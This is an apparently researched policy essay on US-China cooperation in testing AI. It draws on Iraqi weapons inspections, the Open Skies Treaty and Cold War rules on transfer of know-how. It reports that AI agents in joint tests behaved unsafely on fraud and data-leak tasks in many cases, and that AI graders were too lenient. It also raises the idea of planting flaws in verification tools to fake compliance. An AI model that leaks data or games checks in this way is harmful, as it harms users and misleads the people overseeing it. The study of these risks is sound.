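Verification here means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. The owner already knows the answer, so confirming it is unlikely to make anyone's models better. Still, inspectors in a data center might notice its hardware and security systems, and a partner could build a secret flaw into the verification tools that lets it fake compliance. Researchers suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws in them.

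Protocols are written procedures and best practices. They mostly record what both sides already know, and drafting them requires no access to a model. The main danger is political, since governments and companies use international standards to promote their own interests. Bucknall and colleagues accuse some Chinese actors of this but call such misuse the exception. They also count a common definition of an AI incident, and rules on who should report what to whom, as protocols. This is encouraging for the US-China channel, because the definition and rules it most obviously lacks are among the safer things to negotiate.

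Shared infrastructure is riskier because people can use it for many purposes. A computing cluster built for safety research could also train a dangerous model, and a partner could tamper with it. But each side could more easily see what the other was doing on a shared system. Software for running tests, such as the UK institute's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, probably carries little risk.

Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations harder to share because they can reveal how to elicit a model's capabilities, provide a measure to guide development, cover sensitive subjects and require access to the systems being tested. They see less danger in research on how reliable tests are, or in tests for biased and false content. They don't advise against cooperating on evaluations or infrastructure.

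The ranking by Bucknall and colleagues is useful, but it covers only the risks of each area, not the benefits. The safest work may also teach the participants least about each other. Two governments could agree on an excellent incident form and still know nothing about each other's strongest models. The categories also overlap. In November, Bessent spoke of exchanging best practices for testing advanced models. He could have meant general advice like the NAAIMES guide, which would count as a protocol, or detailed elicitation methods, which would be among the most sensitive things to share.

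### What the allied institutes have tested

Friendly governments have shared little secret material in their joint tests so far. The network that ran the 2024 pilot now links institutes from the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and Britain but not China.

In the pilot, the three teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, and used only public tests. Besides the reading and mathematics tests, the American team ran questions in fourteen languages, and the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The institutes acknowledged that the reading and mathematics tests were probably too easy to be informative, but they mainly wanted to practice testing together.

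Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, whose results the network published in February 2025. It covered ten languages and two more models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Human reviewers found errors in the automatic grading, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Britain also tested Mistral Large on Cybench and on an internal French cyber benchmark. That benchmark seems to be the most sensitive thing any member contributed to these exercises, and France was sharing it with friendly governments.

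The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which can use tools. One half covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not move real money. UK AISI reports that, even in its best language, one agent behaved safely in only about 57 percent of tasks and the other in about 35 percent. The best rate in an earlier exercise based on conversation was about 99 percent. The AI models that graded the agents disagreed with human graders in 23 and 28 percent of cases, usually because they were too lenient.

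For the cyber half, testers ran two open-source models on Cybench and on 79 tasks from Intercode, another public benchmark. Seah and colleagues do not list the United States as a participant, although the testers used Cybench code from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two accounts of the test contradict each other on one finding. UK AISI writes that Model F became less accurate when testers made its output more random, while Seah and colleagues attribute the decline to Model E. This slip is harmless among allies, but a suspicious rival might wonder which account to believe.

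The third exercise also showed that agents could mishandle sensitive data with no attacker involved (Singapore AISI, 2026). South Korea and Singapore then tested agents on everyday, multi-step tasks, as described in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). The network has since concentrated on shared methods. Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and in Seoul in July 2026, when they completed their guide to automated tests. The guide leaves out agent tests and adversarial testing of safeguards. Even among friendly countries, the American center promises to "advocate for U.S. interests", according to its parent agency, NIST (2026).

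The network's exercises show that institutes can learn a good deal about testing from public models and mostly public questions, but they offer little evidence on what would happen if rivals tested an unreleased model together. In 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, although their governments already share intelligence.

### Doubts about talks with China

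Some American critics doubt that AI agreements with China are worth much. Writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, two weeks before the September summit, Harding (2026) argued in *Xi Comes to Washington* that US officials should doubt that guardrails they can't enforce or verify will "meaningfully constrain Chinese behavior". As a warning, Harding cited growing evidence that China was not keeping commitments from the May summit, including purchases of farm goods. Harding also opposed any agreement that weakens controls on advanced chips or other technologies that could strengthen China's military.

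Harding doesn't discuss joint tests, but the argument applies to them. A visiting team could promise not to train models on the questions or keep copies of the answers, but the host would struggle to check. Harding considers the United States well ahead in hardware and software, and quotes analysts who say it has 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that is no longer short of computing power. If the analysts are right, leaked elicitation methods would be especially valuable to China now, because they would help it get more out of the chips it already has.

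The usual reply is that China can learn much of this anyway. Cybench is public, and so is the American center's code for running it. Researchers in the United States and China work together more than those in any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and since 2017 China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety. Chinese laboratories also have capable models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that researchers at universities in Finland and China credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. Anthropic and OpenAI noted in December that "American labs are not the only research labs". They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research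 won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The reply is convincing for a test like the 2024 pilot, where a Chinese team would have seen an open model answer published questions. The 63 weaknesses only partly support it, because they concern post-quantum technologies, not the older cryptography whose flaws the American companies are keeping secret. The reply does not cover unreleased models, private weapons questions or the best elicitation methods, from which a government would learn the most about what its rival's AI can do.

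## When inspectors also gather intelligence: Iraq and the Open Skies Treaty

A visiting team may pick up a rival's secrets by accident, but a government can also send people to collect them deliberately. American intelligence agencies reportedly did so in Iraq in the 1990s, under cover of United Nations weapons inspections. By contrast, the Open Skies Treaty, which NATO members and former Soviet-bloc countries signed in 1992, made collecting information its agreed purpose and limited how much each country could see.

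### A strong mandate and borrowed staff

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers, and declare their locations within 15 days. A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, would inspect the declared sites and any others it chose. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would do the same for nuclear weapons. Other countries could not buy Iraqi oil until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied.

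UNSCOM had sweeping powers but few resources of its own. Governments lent and paid most of its staff, as the United Nations (2000) later acknowledged in its plan for a successor. They also supplied much of its equipment and gave it photographs from American U-2 spy planes. Inspectors signed contracts promising never to reveal their findings to their governments, according to Lynch (1999) in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, but those governments still paid most of them. This conflict of interest became apparent in the first year, when American team leaders reported directly to Washington from an inspection. UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, says he put a stop to it.

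In 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, and UNSCOM learned how elaborately Iraq had been hiding its weapons programs. The Special Security Organization, which ran much of the concealment, also guarded Saddam. Anyone who tracked its trucks and radio calls to find weapons would also learn a good deal about how to find Saddam.

### The scanners and the camera relays

In early 1996, UNSCOM began listening to these units. Inspectors in Baghdad used commercial scanners supplied by the United States to pick up radio and cell phone calls, and British and Israeli analysts helped them interpret what they heard. The inspectors hoped to catch Iraqis moving evidence ahead of an inspection.

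The public learned of this on January 6, 1999, from Lynch in the *Boston Globe* and Gellman in the *Washington Post*. *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* (Gellman, 1999) quoted a 1996 memo in which Ekeus complained to the director of the CIA that UNSCOM had been "denied access to the data" from three of its own collection missions. Confidants of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan told Gellman that Annan was convinced Washington had used the operation to penetrate Saddam's security apparatus. Annan's spokesman rejected that account of his views the same day, in *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (United Nations, 1999).

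US officials soon confirmed the core of the story. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that they admitted receiving intelligence from the inspections but called it a byproduct. They also said Washington had installed the listening equipment at UNSCOM's request. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, Washington gave the intercepts about weapons to UNSCOM's second chairman, the Australian Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, and kept other material. The officials blamed Iraq for using the same people to guard its weapons and its leader.

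Scott Ritter, a former US Marine who led UNSCOM's work on Iraqi concealment, made a more serious allegation. He told Lynch that the United States had bullied its way into control of the eavesdropping in spring 1998 and had largely automated it by July. He said the Americans had not once briefed UNSCOM on the results by the time he resigned in August. Butler called the charge that he had handed the operation to the Americans "completely false".

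Other reporting supports part of Ritter's account. *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) reports that in March 1998 UNSCOM adopted an American eavesdropping system to which only a handful of Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders had full access. The Irish Times' *UN must \`act firmly' on US spy charges* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the device sent its data by satellite to the US National Security Agency, which sent some of it back. Ritter therefore seems to have been right about who controlled the data, but probably wrong that UNSCOM received nothing. If the material went only to Butler and Duelfer, he may never have seen it.

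On March 2, the *Washington Post* reported a separate operation that UNSCOM had not known about. The article, *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (Gellman, 1999), relied on unnamed US government employees and on documents. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and inspectors used to drive out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives. They fitted the stations with hidden antennas that could intercept microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops, and placed some of the stations near important military communication points.

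These intercepts had nothing to do with banned weapons. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in an Iraqi army corps's troop rotations. A US official explained that Washington had not wanted to depend on a multinational body that might stop operating. Officials had also weighed the danger of discrediting arms inspections, but thought discovery unlikely. They may have been too confident, because an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and guessed that Americans were behind them. British intelligence intercepted the agent's report and asked the National Security Agency for an explanation, but did not get one.

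The evidence for the hidden antennas is good but weaker than the evidence for the scanners. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have found anything odd. The US government neither confirmed nor denied it, but the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat their earlier denials that agents had worked on UNSCOM teams without UNSCOM's knowledge. Butler denied knowing of the operation and told associates that he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers" if the story was true.

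### Did inspection data guide the bombing?

The United States and Britain bombed Iraq from December 16 to 19, 1998, in Operation Desert Fox, just after UNSCOM's staff had left the country. The bombs hit the headquarters of the Special Security Organization and the home of the official who ran the concealment effort. Lynch thought it unclear whether the eavesdropping had helped planners choose these targets.

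Eleven days later, the defense analyst William Arkin (1999) was much more definite, writing in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* that pilots and missile crews attacked particular buildings using folders based on those UNSCOM had compiled to inspect them. Arkin had the target list and had been in touch with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. Of the 100 targets, 49 were palaces, security units and other supports of the regime, and 35 were air defenses. Only 13 were related to chemical or biological weapons or ballistic missiles.

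The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Desert Fox* gives the same seven target categories as Arkin, which supports the list but doesn't show where the targeting data came from. American satellites, defectors and spies could have supplied much of it, and aircraft had already bombed some of the sites in 1991. But the 1991 strikes hit only two installations tied to Saddam's protection, while such sites made up a fifth of the targets in 1998. American planners had clearly learned a great deal in between, and UNSCOM had spent those years studying the same organizations. Inspection data probably helped, but there isn't enough public evidence to determine how much.

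### What the inspections found and destroyed

In early 1999, the Security Council asked a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim to assess what the inspections in Iraq had achieved. The UN Security Council's *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999) reported that UNSCOM could account for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported. UNSCOM had overseen or confirmed the elimination of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, over 600 tonnes of chemical agents and some 4,000 tonnes of ingredients for making them. It had also uncovered a biological weapons program whose full existence Iraq had hidden until 1995, and had the main production plant, Al Hakam, destroyed. The IAEA had removed the last weapon-usable nuclear material in February 1994.

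A list from UNSCOM (1998) gives only 38,537 chemical munitions, apparently because it leaves out those Iraq got rid of without supervision. The panel also named open questions, such as 550 mustard-agent shells that Iraq said it had lost and gaps in Iraq's account of the nerve agent VX. The panel was hardly neutral, since 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, as Springer points out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. But American investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles, which suggests that the inspections worked better than even the panel believed.

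Much of this success did not depend on the eavesdropping. The IAEA had finished most of its destruction work by the end of 1992, and the defection in 1995 exposed much of what Iraq was still hiding. Ekeus says the eavesdropping helped UNSCOM counter Iraqi concealment, but he does not name a weapon that it uncovered.

Iraq had barred inspectors in August 1998 and stopped the monitoring in October, months before newspapers reported the spying, so the scandal alone did not end the inspections. But the reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Iraq had long accused it of espionage, and the accusation now looked at least partly true. Russia wanted to abolish UNSCOM, and Butler announced in February that he would not seek another term.

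### New rules for UNMOVIC

In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC. The UN's plan for UNMOVIC addressed each way governments had gained influence over UNSCOM. The UN would employ and pay most of the staff, who could not take instructions from any government. The chairman would have to approve any expert a government offered for free. UNMOVIC's own technical division would install and maintain all its equipment, which would have made it harder to hide antennas in a relay station. A single office would receive intelligence from governments, and the flow would be "one-way only", so governments could give tips but would get nothing back.

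These rules were sensible, but they could not stop a spy agency from secretly recruiting an inspector. The plan also let officials tell intelligence agencies which subjects interested them, and asking about a particular factory reveals something about what inspectors have seen there.

Independence also had drawbacks. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left, and those who remained had to compete for the new jobs. Intelligence agencies may also share less with an organization that includes their rivals. Gordon Oehler, who had run the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, told Weiner that letting in the French, Chinese and Russians would "kill" the exchange of secret information. UNMOVIC had little chance to show whether its rules worked, because Iraq kept inspectors out until November 2002 and they left in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion.

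### Open Skies: agreeing to be watched

President Eisenhower suggested in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. President George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989, and the resulting treaty took effect in 2002. It eventually had 34 members, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe.

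The negotiators limited how much detail the aircraft could record. Ordinary cameras could have a resolution no finer than 30 centimeters, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck but not to study the tank's equipment. The limits were 50 centimeters for infrared sensors and three meters for radar. Each country also had to accept a set number of flights a year, up to 42 for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus together. The visitors gave 72 hours' notice before arriving and could fly over any part of the country, including military bases, unless there was a safety hazard.

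Other rules made secret collection difficult. Members' experts examined each type of aircraft and its sensors before certifying it, and the host could search the plane again before a flight. Host officials flew on board, and a host that still had doubts could insist on providing the aircraft itself. Any member could buy copies of the pictures, so a country could see what its rivals had obtained from each flight, whereas Iraq had no such assurance about what UNSCOM collected.

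American officials complained that Russia broke the treaty's rules. It restricted the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, and kept aircraft away from its border with the Georgian breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia. In September 2019, it refused to let an American and Canadian flight pass over a major military exercise. American officials also complained that Russia learned too much from its own flights over the United States. Military and intelligence officials worried about its move from film to digital cameras because analysts could process digital images more easily. When the Trump administration announced in May 2020 that it would leave the treaty, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Russia appeared to be using the images to help plan strikes on American and European infrastructure.

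The treaty's defenders replied that Russia had spy satellites and could buy commercial images about as sharp as the treaty allowed. The United States flew over Russia far more often than Russia flew over the United States. Allies without their own satellites depended on the flights, and governments could show the pictures publicly, which they rarely do with secret satellite images. Defenders wanted to settle the disputes over Kaliningrad and the Georgian border within the treaty. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* counts Open Skies among the agreements that made relations between Russia and the West more stable and predictable.

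The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass their images to Washington. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021.

The complaint about intelligence was the weaker of the two, because the United States had agreed to a treaty that allowed Russia to photograph infrastructure. The point about satellites answers it well, but also implies that the flights added little to what Washington already knew. The flights were useful mainly to the allies, and because they produced pictures that everyone could discuss. The worry about digital cameras deserves more attention, because negotiators had fixed the resolution in 1992 but could not limit what analysts would later be able to extract from a picture or combine it with.

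### When no level of access will do

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, formally model the problem behind both cases. One state might arm in secret, and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. The second state can rely on its own satellites and spies, or the first can open itself to inspection. Inspection makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also show the inspecting state how to win a war. A deal can therefore work only if detection is likely enough that cheating isn't worthwhile, and the access isn't so revealing that the inspecting state would do better to attack than to keep its word.

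In slightly simplified notation, the first requirement is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right side is what a state can expect to gain by cheating. Trying to arm costs k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. Success is worth W, and V is what the state would get if the deal collapsed. The left side is what it can expect to lose. S is the extra value the deal creates, which is also the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance. The cheater loses this reward if it succeeds, because the new weapons become visible, or if monitoring catches an unsuccessful attempt, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ discounts the future.

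Suppose δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, λ is 0.2, S is 10, W − V is 40 and k is 2. Cheating then brings an expected gain of 6 and an expected loss of 2 + 8τ, so monitoring must have at least a 50 percent chance of catching an attempt in each period.

The second requirement limits how much access inspectors can have. The more they see, the more their government could gain by attacking while the other state is exposed. The inspected state could expel the inspectors and arm openly. If the payoffs the two states expect from these alternatives add up to more than the total benefits of peace, no division of those benefits will keep both in the deal.

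No deal is possible when the inspecting state's own intelligence is too weak to deter cheating and the access needed to make up the difference exceeds the ceiling. In the example, this would happen if satellites and spies caught 30 percent of attempts, and any access that raised the figure above 40 percent made an attack worthwhile. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, there would be no ceiling. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would then always be possible, however tempting cheating was, because the inspected state could allow more access.

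They apply the model to Iraq. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It could have proved the suspension by letting inspectors in everywhere, including Saddam's palaces and the offices of his bodyguards. But the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sensitive places like these. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

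This explains Iraq's behavior well. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that, without the conflict between transparency and security, the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war. That is harder to accept, because Washington wanted Saddam gone and might not have settled for proof that he had disarmed.

The model also fits some agreements that succeeded. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies and journalists could see under construction, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. British officials opposed inspections partly because these would have revealed how few supplies their forces had. In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realized that it couldn't accept the same access to its own factories, and the two sides settled for less. At one Soviet plant, the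 Americans would use an early information barrier, a sensor that recognized banned missiles without revealing the details of permitted ones.

### Inspecting an AI data center

The US-China plans of 2026 do not include inspections of this kind, but proposals for limits on AI often do. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computing power and let the other side monitor it. The agreement would aim to give warning of new models without capping what either country could build.

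Part of this would be easy to check from outside. A large data center takes up a lot of space and uses a great deal of electricity, so satellites can find it, much as spies once found half-built battleships. It is much harder to see what the chips inside are doing. The same cluster may train a new model in the morning and answer customers' questions or process military intelligence in the afternoon. Daley writes that to tell these uses apart, a monitor might ask for the number of chips, how they are connected, how busy they are, the network traffic and details of the training itself.

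An inspecting government could learn how quickly its rival can put computing power to use, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings do national security work. A close look at the power supply, cooling and network would also help it plan sabotage or a cyberattack. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer in a country where private companies own the sites and have no part in national security. American AI laboratories are private companies, but they sell services to governments and keep some of their most valuable secrets in the data centers. In China, where the state is generally more secretive, inspections could expose even more.

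Governments' beliefs about AI matter as much as the buildings being inspected. If a government thinks that one secret training run could give its rival a lasting lead, then W − V is very large, and the model requires almost certain detection. Inspectors would then need more access to sites where access is already dangerous. By the same logic, a promise to report serious accidents is much easier to make, because a country would gain little by breaking it and its rival would need less proof of compliance.

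*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that a tool that improves monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach if it also improves espionage. Daley describes how this could happen with AI. Analysts could combine even a harmless-looking list of dates and chip-hours with satellite images and job advertisements to work out when a laboratory will release its next model. They could also study the list again later with stronger AI systems. A country that fears this will share less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

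Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the inspected country should be able to check for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work for AI computing against a determined state. Open Skies came close to it for aerial photographs, but a photograph is simpler than the records of a training run.

The hidden antennas are more directly relevant to joint AI tests. A foreign institute that brings its own testing software into a laboratory's network is in much the same position as the technicians who built UNSCOM's relays. The software has a legitimate purpose and a reason to send data out, and the hosts may not understand every part of it. The hosts would be wise to inspect the code as thoroughly as Open Skies hosts searched a visiting plane, or to insist, as those hosts could, on supplying the equipment themselves.

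## How scientific exchange passes on know-how: the 1976 Bucy report and after

Engineers who work with foreign colleagues can, without breaking any rule, pass on the skill of making things, which is broader than the particular secret a spy usually looks for. In the mid-1970s, as American companies sold more technology to the Soviet bloc, the Pentagon asked a task force of officials and executives which kinds of contact passed on the most know-how. J. Fred Bucy of the electronics company Texas Instruments chaired the task force, and its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is usually called the Bucy report.

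### Teaching versus selling

The task force had separate subcommittees for airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics. All four concluded that the United States should mainly protect know-how in design and manufacturing, or "the detail of how to do things". They considered applied research and most finished products much less important.

If a country buys an advanced jet engine, its engineers can take it apart, but they won't learn the casting temperatures or which designs failed. The task force thought that reverse engineering rarely revealed how to make current products. If the seller instead teaches the engineers to design and build engines, they can make as many as they like and improve them on their own, and the seller can't take that knowledge back. The task force therefore saw no point in asking buyers to promise to use know-how only for civilian purposes.

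It ranked 17 ways of transferring technology and found that receivers learned most when the giver actively taught them. In an active relationship, the receiver asks for specific information, tries it, runs into new problems and comes back with more questions, usually for several years. In a passive one, the giver only supplies products or information that it has already made widely available. The task force did not consider AI, but its ranking translates fairly well:

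| Effectiveness | Examples from 1976 | Rough equivalent in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| High | Factories handed over ready to run, joint ventures, technical exchanges with ongoing contact | Two teams testing an unreleased model together for months |
| Medium | Consulting, engineering documents, equipment supplied with know-how | Detailed elicitation methods, with advice from the people who developed them |
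| Moderate | Commercial visits, documented proposals | A short visit to watch a test |
| Low | Product sales without maintenance data, trade exhibits, commercial literature | Published tests and scores |

The task force admitted that the ranking was arbitrary, though the four subcommittees agreed closely. The ranking rested on their members' experience, and nobody had traced a sample of losses to see how the knowledge got out. Most subcommittee members were industry executives, whose companies stood to gain from looser controls on ordinary product sales.

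The ranking also leaves out government-to-government scientific exchanges, the arrangement most like a joint AI test. These exchanges were fairly new, and the task force did not study them. It wrote only that they could obviously transfer technology and that officials should monitor them carefully.

Some machines worried the task force almost as much as teaching did. It used the term "keystone" equipment for a machine that completed a production line whose other parts were easy to get. A factory might be unable to make a missile component without such a machine, even if the machine was a small part of the factory. Computer-controlled test equipment often qualified. Today, a good automatic grader for a dangerous skill could be the missing piece for a developer who already has the chips and a capable model.

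Another part of the argument, that a product reveals little about how to make it, fits AI badly. Having a jet engine teaches a rival little about how to build one, but a rival can use an AI model's answers to train another model (distillation), and stolen weights work as soon as someone loads them onto suitable computers. Access to an AI product can therefore reveal almost as much as lessons from its makers.

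The task force also advised officials to consider how far behind the receiving country was. They could approve an export that gave it a small step forward, since it would soon take that step anyway, but should refuse one that gave it a revolutionary jump. Under this rule, American testers could discuss methods that Chinese laboratories are about to find for themselves, but could not share a discovery like the unpublished cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026.

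### A short list that grew to 700 pages

Bucy's ideas entered American law three years later through the Export Administration Act of 1979, which shifted the emphasis of export controls from goods to technologies. Wallerstein, in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, finds the task force's influence clearest in the provision that ordered a Militarily Critical Technologies List, which was to cover manufacturing know-how, keystone equipment and maintenance skills.

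The task force had wanted fewer controls so that officials could concentrate on the dangerous cases, but by 1982 the list was about 700 pages long. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a draft included techniques for making microwave tubes and solar cells, which companies in several parts of the world used for ordinary commercial products. Part of the list was classified, so some exporters who were supposed to follow it could not read that part.

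A list of AI methods too sensitive to share with China could easily grow in the same way. An official will be blamed for leaving off a method that later proves dangerous, but nobody is likely to notice if an extra entry prevents a useful conversation.

### The sales that critics blamed

The United States and the Soviet Union began scientific exchanges before this debate. In 1958, both countries declassified some of their nuclear fusion research, which helped the whole field. Their academies of sciences agreed in 1959 to exchange visitors and hold joint symposia. Between 1972 and 1974, during the easing of tensions called détente, the two governments added eleven agreements on science and technology. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed one on the peaceful uses of atomic energy at the White House in June 1973.

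Trade in advanced technology grew at the same time and produced the best-known cases of leakage. In 1972, the Commerce Department let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which missile guidance systems need. According to a common account quoted on the blog WeaponsMan, the grinders allowed the Soviets to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile and make their missiles more accurate.

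The sale certainly happened. GAO's *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), a review by Congress's auditors, found that every official who reviewed the sale understood that the machines would probably ease a Soviet military shortage of precision bearings. Four months before the approval, an interagency committee had unanimously recommended refusing the sale. Officials reconsidered after Nixon's visit to Moscow, on the grounds that foreign companies sold comparable machines. A Commerce Department technician then watched an American and a Swiss grinder run side by side at a Swiss factory and judged them equal. The Defense Department dropped its objection without asking whether the Swiss might be persuaded not to sell.

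The claim about the missiles is much weaker. US intelligence agencies did list ball-bearing machinery among the notable Soviet acquisitions for missiles, but GAO did not establish that the American grinders made any missile more accurate. The timing also weakens the claim. The Soviet Union was flight-testing missiles with several independently aimed warheads by the summer of 1973, which left about a year to deliver the machines, install them, make the bearings and build them into guidance systems. If the Swiss machines were as good, a refusal might only have delayed the purchase.

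In another case, from 1970, the Commerce Department licensed five systems that help oil companies find petroleum underground. They contained array processors, fast computing devices that the US Naval Research Laboratory was already adapting to hunt submarines. Reviewers compared the equipment's speed with existing limits but never discussed its military use. This was clearly a licensing failure, although GAO did not establish whether the Soviet navy ever benefited. An official observing a joint AI test could make the same mistake by checking only the list of forbidden subjects and missing a new method that isn't on it.

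The sale that best supports Bucy's argument involved a company's protective coatings for engine parts. The Soviets already had the most sensitive compound but did not know how to formulate it. The Defense Department at first opposed giving them the technical data because the US Air Force used the company's coatings in many of its engines. But in 1978 it accepted a compromise that limited what the company could demonstrate or explain about applying them. GAO called the arrangement "unenforceable and poorly conceived". Washington revoked the licenses in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but by then the company had handed over all the data and given part of the training. The government had much the same information when it revoked the licenses as when it approved them. Although the loss of know-how is well documented, its effect on Soviet military engines is not.

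All of these were commercial sales. They show that the Soviet Union wanted American know-how and sometimes got it, but they don't show that visiting scientists took it back with them.

### How much left through the laboratories

The Reagan administration also suspected the scientists. In 1982 it planned to press academics to reduce Soviet access to American research, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). A National Academies panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined whether the evidence justified this. The Defense Department helped pay for the study. The panel's 19 members included a former director of the National Security Agency, and all received secret briefings from the intelligence agencies.

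The Corson panel agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology with military uses. But according to Admiral Bobby Inman, a senior intelligence official, about 70 percent of the militarily significant part came through Soviet and East European intelligence services, by both open and secret methods. Most of the rest came from legal purchases and publications, and only "a small percentage" from scientists and students. The panel could not check Inman's figures.

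Six members with the highest clearances investigated further. Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982), in *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel*, described Soviet bloc visitors who strayed from their agreed subjects or evaded travel restrictions, and a few who clearly broke the law, for example by leaving material for spies to collect. They found no sign that these episodes had improved an identifiable Soviet weapon. They also thought some of the suspicions were naive. For example, intelligence officers worried about visitors who spent too long in the library, though most American researchers would have spent as long there.

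Corson later said there was "simply no evidence" of a large outflow from universities, according to *Panel Discounts Scientific Security Leaks*, a press report from the time. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was hearing the opposite from some of his advisers.

The finding deserves some caution, partly because the government began coordinated data collection on the problem only in late 1981. To prove that a leak mattered, an analyst would have to trace knowledge from an American laboratory to a Soviet one and then into a weapon. Hardly anyone had managed this even for the thefts, so the lack of such proof for scientific visits is only moderate evidence that the visits were harmless.

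The US government had also been screening visitors since the 1950s. A committee of intelligence and other officials formally reviewed only about 7 percent of the proposed programs it received, and judged about a third of those, or a little over 2 percent of all proposals, to pose significant problems. The government usually changed the program or itinerary and let the visit go ahead. Deutch and colleagues acknowledged that this screening partly explained the low leakage, so the panel's finding supports screened exchanges but doesn't show that unscreened ones would be safe.

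Screening could also go too far. In 1981, the State Department wanted four universities to limit a visiting Soviet robotics expert, N. V. Umnov, to theoretical work and keep him away from all research funded by the Defense Department, classified or not. Stanford replied that it could not receive him on those terms. The universities and the government never reached a compromise.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because Bucy's task force asked which kinds of contact could teach the most, while Corson's National Academies panel asked how much know-how had actually leaked. The panel agreed that long working relationships and apprenticeships were the most effective way to pass on research know-how. But most of the visitors had come to universities to study basic science, which is several steps away from manufacturing.

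American scientists learned things too. Soviet researchers were strong in subjects such as plasma physics, and American participants brought back significant information on Soviet military technology. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy, meaning that the country should rely mainly on staying ahead. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless all four of the following were true:

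- The technology was developing quickly, with little time between basic science and its application.
- It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

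Joint tests of frontier AI would easily meet the first two conditions. A new way of running agents can go from a research paper to a working product within weeks, and the people who discover it often also build the product. Whether joint tests meet the third condition depends on what they test. A better method of finding software flaws could help a military at once, but a better test for biased answers would not. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because China has its own laboratories, though the best elicitation methods and tests of unreleased models might meet it.

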